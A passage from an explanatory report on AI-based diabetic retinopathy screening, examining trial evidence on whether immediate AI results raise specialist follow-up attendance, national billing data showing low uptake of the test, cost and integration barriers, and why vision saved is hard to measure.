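Overall, people in the AI groups were 1.89 times as likely to attend (interval 1.18 to 3.03), with an average difference of 24 percentage points. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. The results varied far more than chance would produce, and several programmes combined the AI with other measures, such as text reminders or a phone call to book the appointment. Leigh and colleagues' estimate that one extra person attends for about every four screened overstates the benefit, because the 24 points apply only to people who were due to see an eye doctor, and most people who take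 the test get a negative result.

*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports that, at Stanford, 99 of 279 people attended an eye appointment after IDx-DR, compared with 14 of 117 after a specialist read their images remotely. The difference is large, but the pandemic may account for part of it. The programme began in September 2019, so the period of specialist reading included the first year of the pandemic, when many people avoided clinics. The study also counted only appointments at the university's own eye institute, so patients who went elsewhere were counted as not attending.

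The Rwandan trial gives the best estimate of the effect of speed alone. Software graded everyone, and the researchers randomly assigned people with referable DR to hear the result immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the photographs. Immediate results raised attendance by 11.9 percentage points (p = 0.048). If that estimate is about right, speed explains only part of the larger gaps in the American studies, where the comparison groups also differed in other ways.

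### A larger trial with a different system

AI-supported screening nearly doubled attendance in the 2026 trial in Tanzania. The trial used SELENA+, owned by the Singapore company EyRIS, rather than IDx-DR, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* (2025). The researchers needed software that worked offline and kept patients' data in the country. IDx-DR would not have suited them because it sends photographs to a server in a data centre.

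Among people who did attend, the AI group came after an average of 10.9 days and the ordinary group after 36.9 days, the centre reports in *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Charities paid for the trial. It is stronger evidence than most of the American studies because it was large and randomised, and both groups had their photographs graded. It is uncertain how well the result applies to American primary care offices, and even in the AI group almost two-thirds of people who needed a specialist didn't see one within eight weeks.

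### What attendance does to the FDA's argument

The FDA's summary counted the people a test would find, but they benefit only if they reach treatment. Of 1,000 clinic patients with diabetes, about 340 will have had no eye exam in the past year. If mtmDR is as common among them as among the trial's ordinary recruits, about 66 have it, and IDx-DR would flag about 58 of them if all 340 took the test. At the attendance rates from Stanford and ACCESS, 20 to 37 of those 58 would see an eye doctor.

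That is a real gain for a short test at a routine appointment, but it is only about a third to a half of the people with undetected disease. The true share could be lower, since people who skip eye examinations may be less likely to keep a follow-up appointment. Clinics might do better if they book the follow-up before the patient leaves.

### How many clinics use it?

The test was still rarely used in 2023, the latest year with national figures. Insurance claims are a reasonable measure of use because autonomous retinal tests have their own billing code, 92229. The code also covers rivals such as EyeArt, so the claims overstate billed use of IDx-DR, but they exclude any tests that clinics don't bill for.

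*Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that Shah, Sokol and colleagues searched the records of 62 American health care organisations with almost five million diabetes patients. Only 3,440 of those patients, fewer than one in a thousand, had a test under the code. The rate barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023, while use of older forms of remote imaging nearly tripled. The database misses many eye examinations, so the trend is more reliable than the rates themselves.

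Other claims data also show low use. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found 14,133 uses of AI software among 16 million privately insured adults between 2018 and 2023. Heart scans accounted for 10,575, which leaves at most 3,558 retinal tests. Medicare's numbers are higher. The retinal code was among its five most used AI codes, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. It ranked below the code for software that looks for signs of a weakly pumping heart in an electrocardiogram, which was used for almost 40,000 people.

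The number of clinics with the test is a poor guide to how many patients take it. Bonavitacola reports that Mass General Brigham in Boston put AI cameras in 20 clinics over three years and has done just over 4,000 examinations, but does not clearly name the system. Each clinic had at least 500 patients with diabetes, or at least 10,000 in all, so testing every patient yearly would take more than twice as many examinations each year as the programme has done in total. Only 72% of its examinations gave a result.

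### Why has uptake been slow?

Money is one obstacle. When the billing code was new, Medicare's regional contractors set their own prices, and several paid $54.51 while another paid less (American Academy of Ophthalmology, *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*). By 2023 the national rate was $45.75. At that rate, 4,000 examinations would bring in about $183,000, or roughly $9,000 per clinic over three years, to cover the camera, the software and the staff's time. The Boston programme relied on grants to install its cameras. Clinics are also still unsure how to bill for the test, and the American Medical Association's journal *CPT Assistant* published a new explanation in May 2026 (*Coding Clarification*).

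The Boston team also had to connect the cameras to the hospital's computer systems and find eye doctors who would accept the patients. Small clinics may find both harder. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, which reports a trial funded by Digital Diagnostics, states that clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities have been slower to adopt IDx-DR. However, almost half of the AI-tested patients in the 62 organisations were Black, about twice the share among patients who had other kinds of imaging. More than 80% of the AI-tested patients lived in the South, so a few large programmes there could account for both figures.

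### Has anyone measured vision saved?

The studies of attendance don't follow patients after they see an eye doctor. Alvin Liu, who led the 2026 Johns Hopkins study, says the next step is to find out whether better access improves patients' long-term vision. Wolf and colleagues cite work on preventing vision loss by Channa, Wolf, Abràmoff and Lehmann (2023), but that is a policy model, which calculates a benefit from assumptions about screening and treatment rather than from observations of patients' sight.

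It would be hard to measure directly how much vision loss testing prevents. In the pivotal trial, about 18 in 1,000 participants had proliferative DR. Laser treatment cut severe vision loss in such eyes by about 9.5 percentage points. Even if all 18 got treatment they would otherwise have missed, that would spare roughly two people in every 1,000 tested from severe vision loss. Treating DME and catching disease earlier would add to the benefit, but a trial would probably still have to follow tens of thousands of people for years to detect it.
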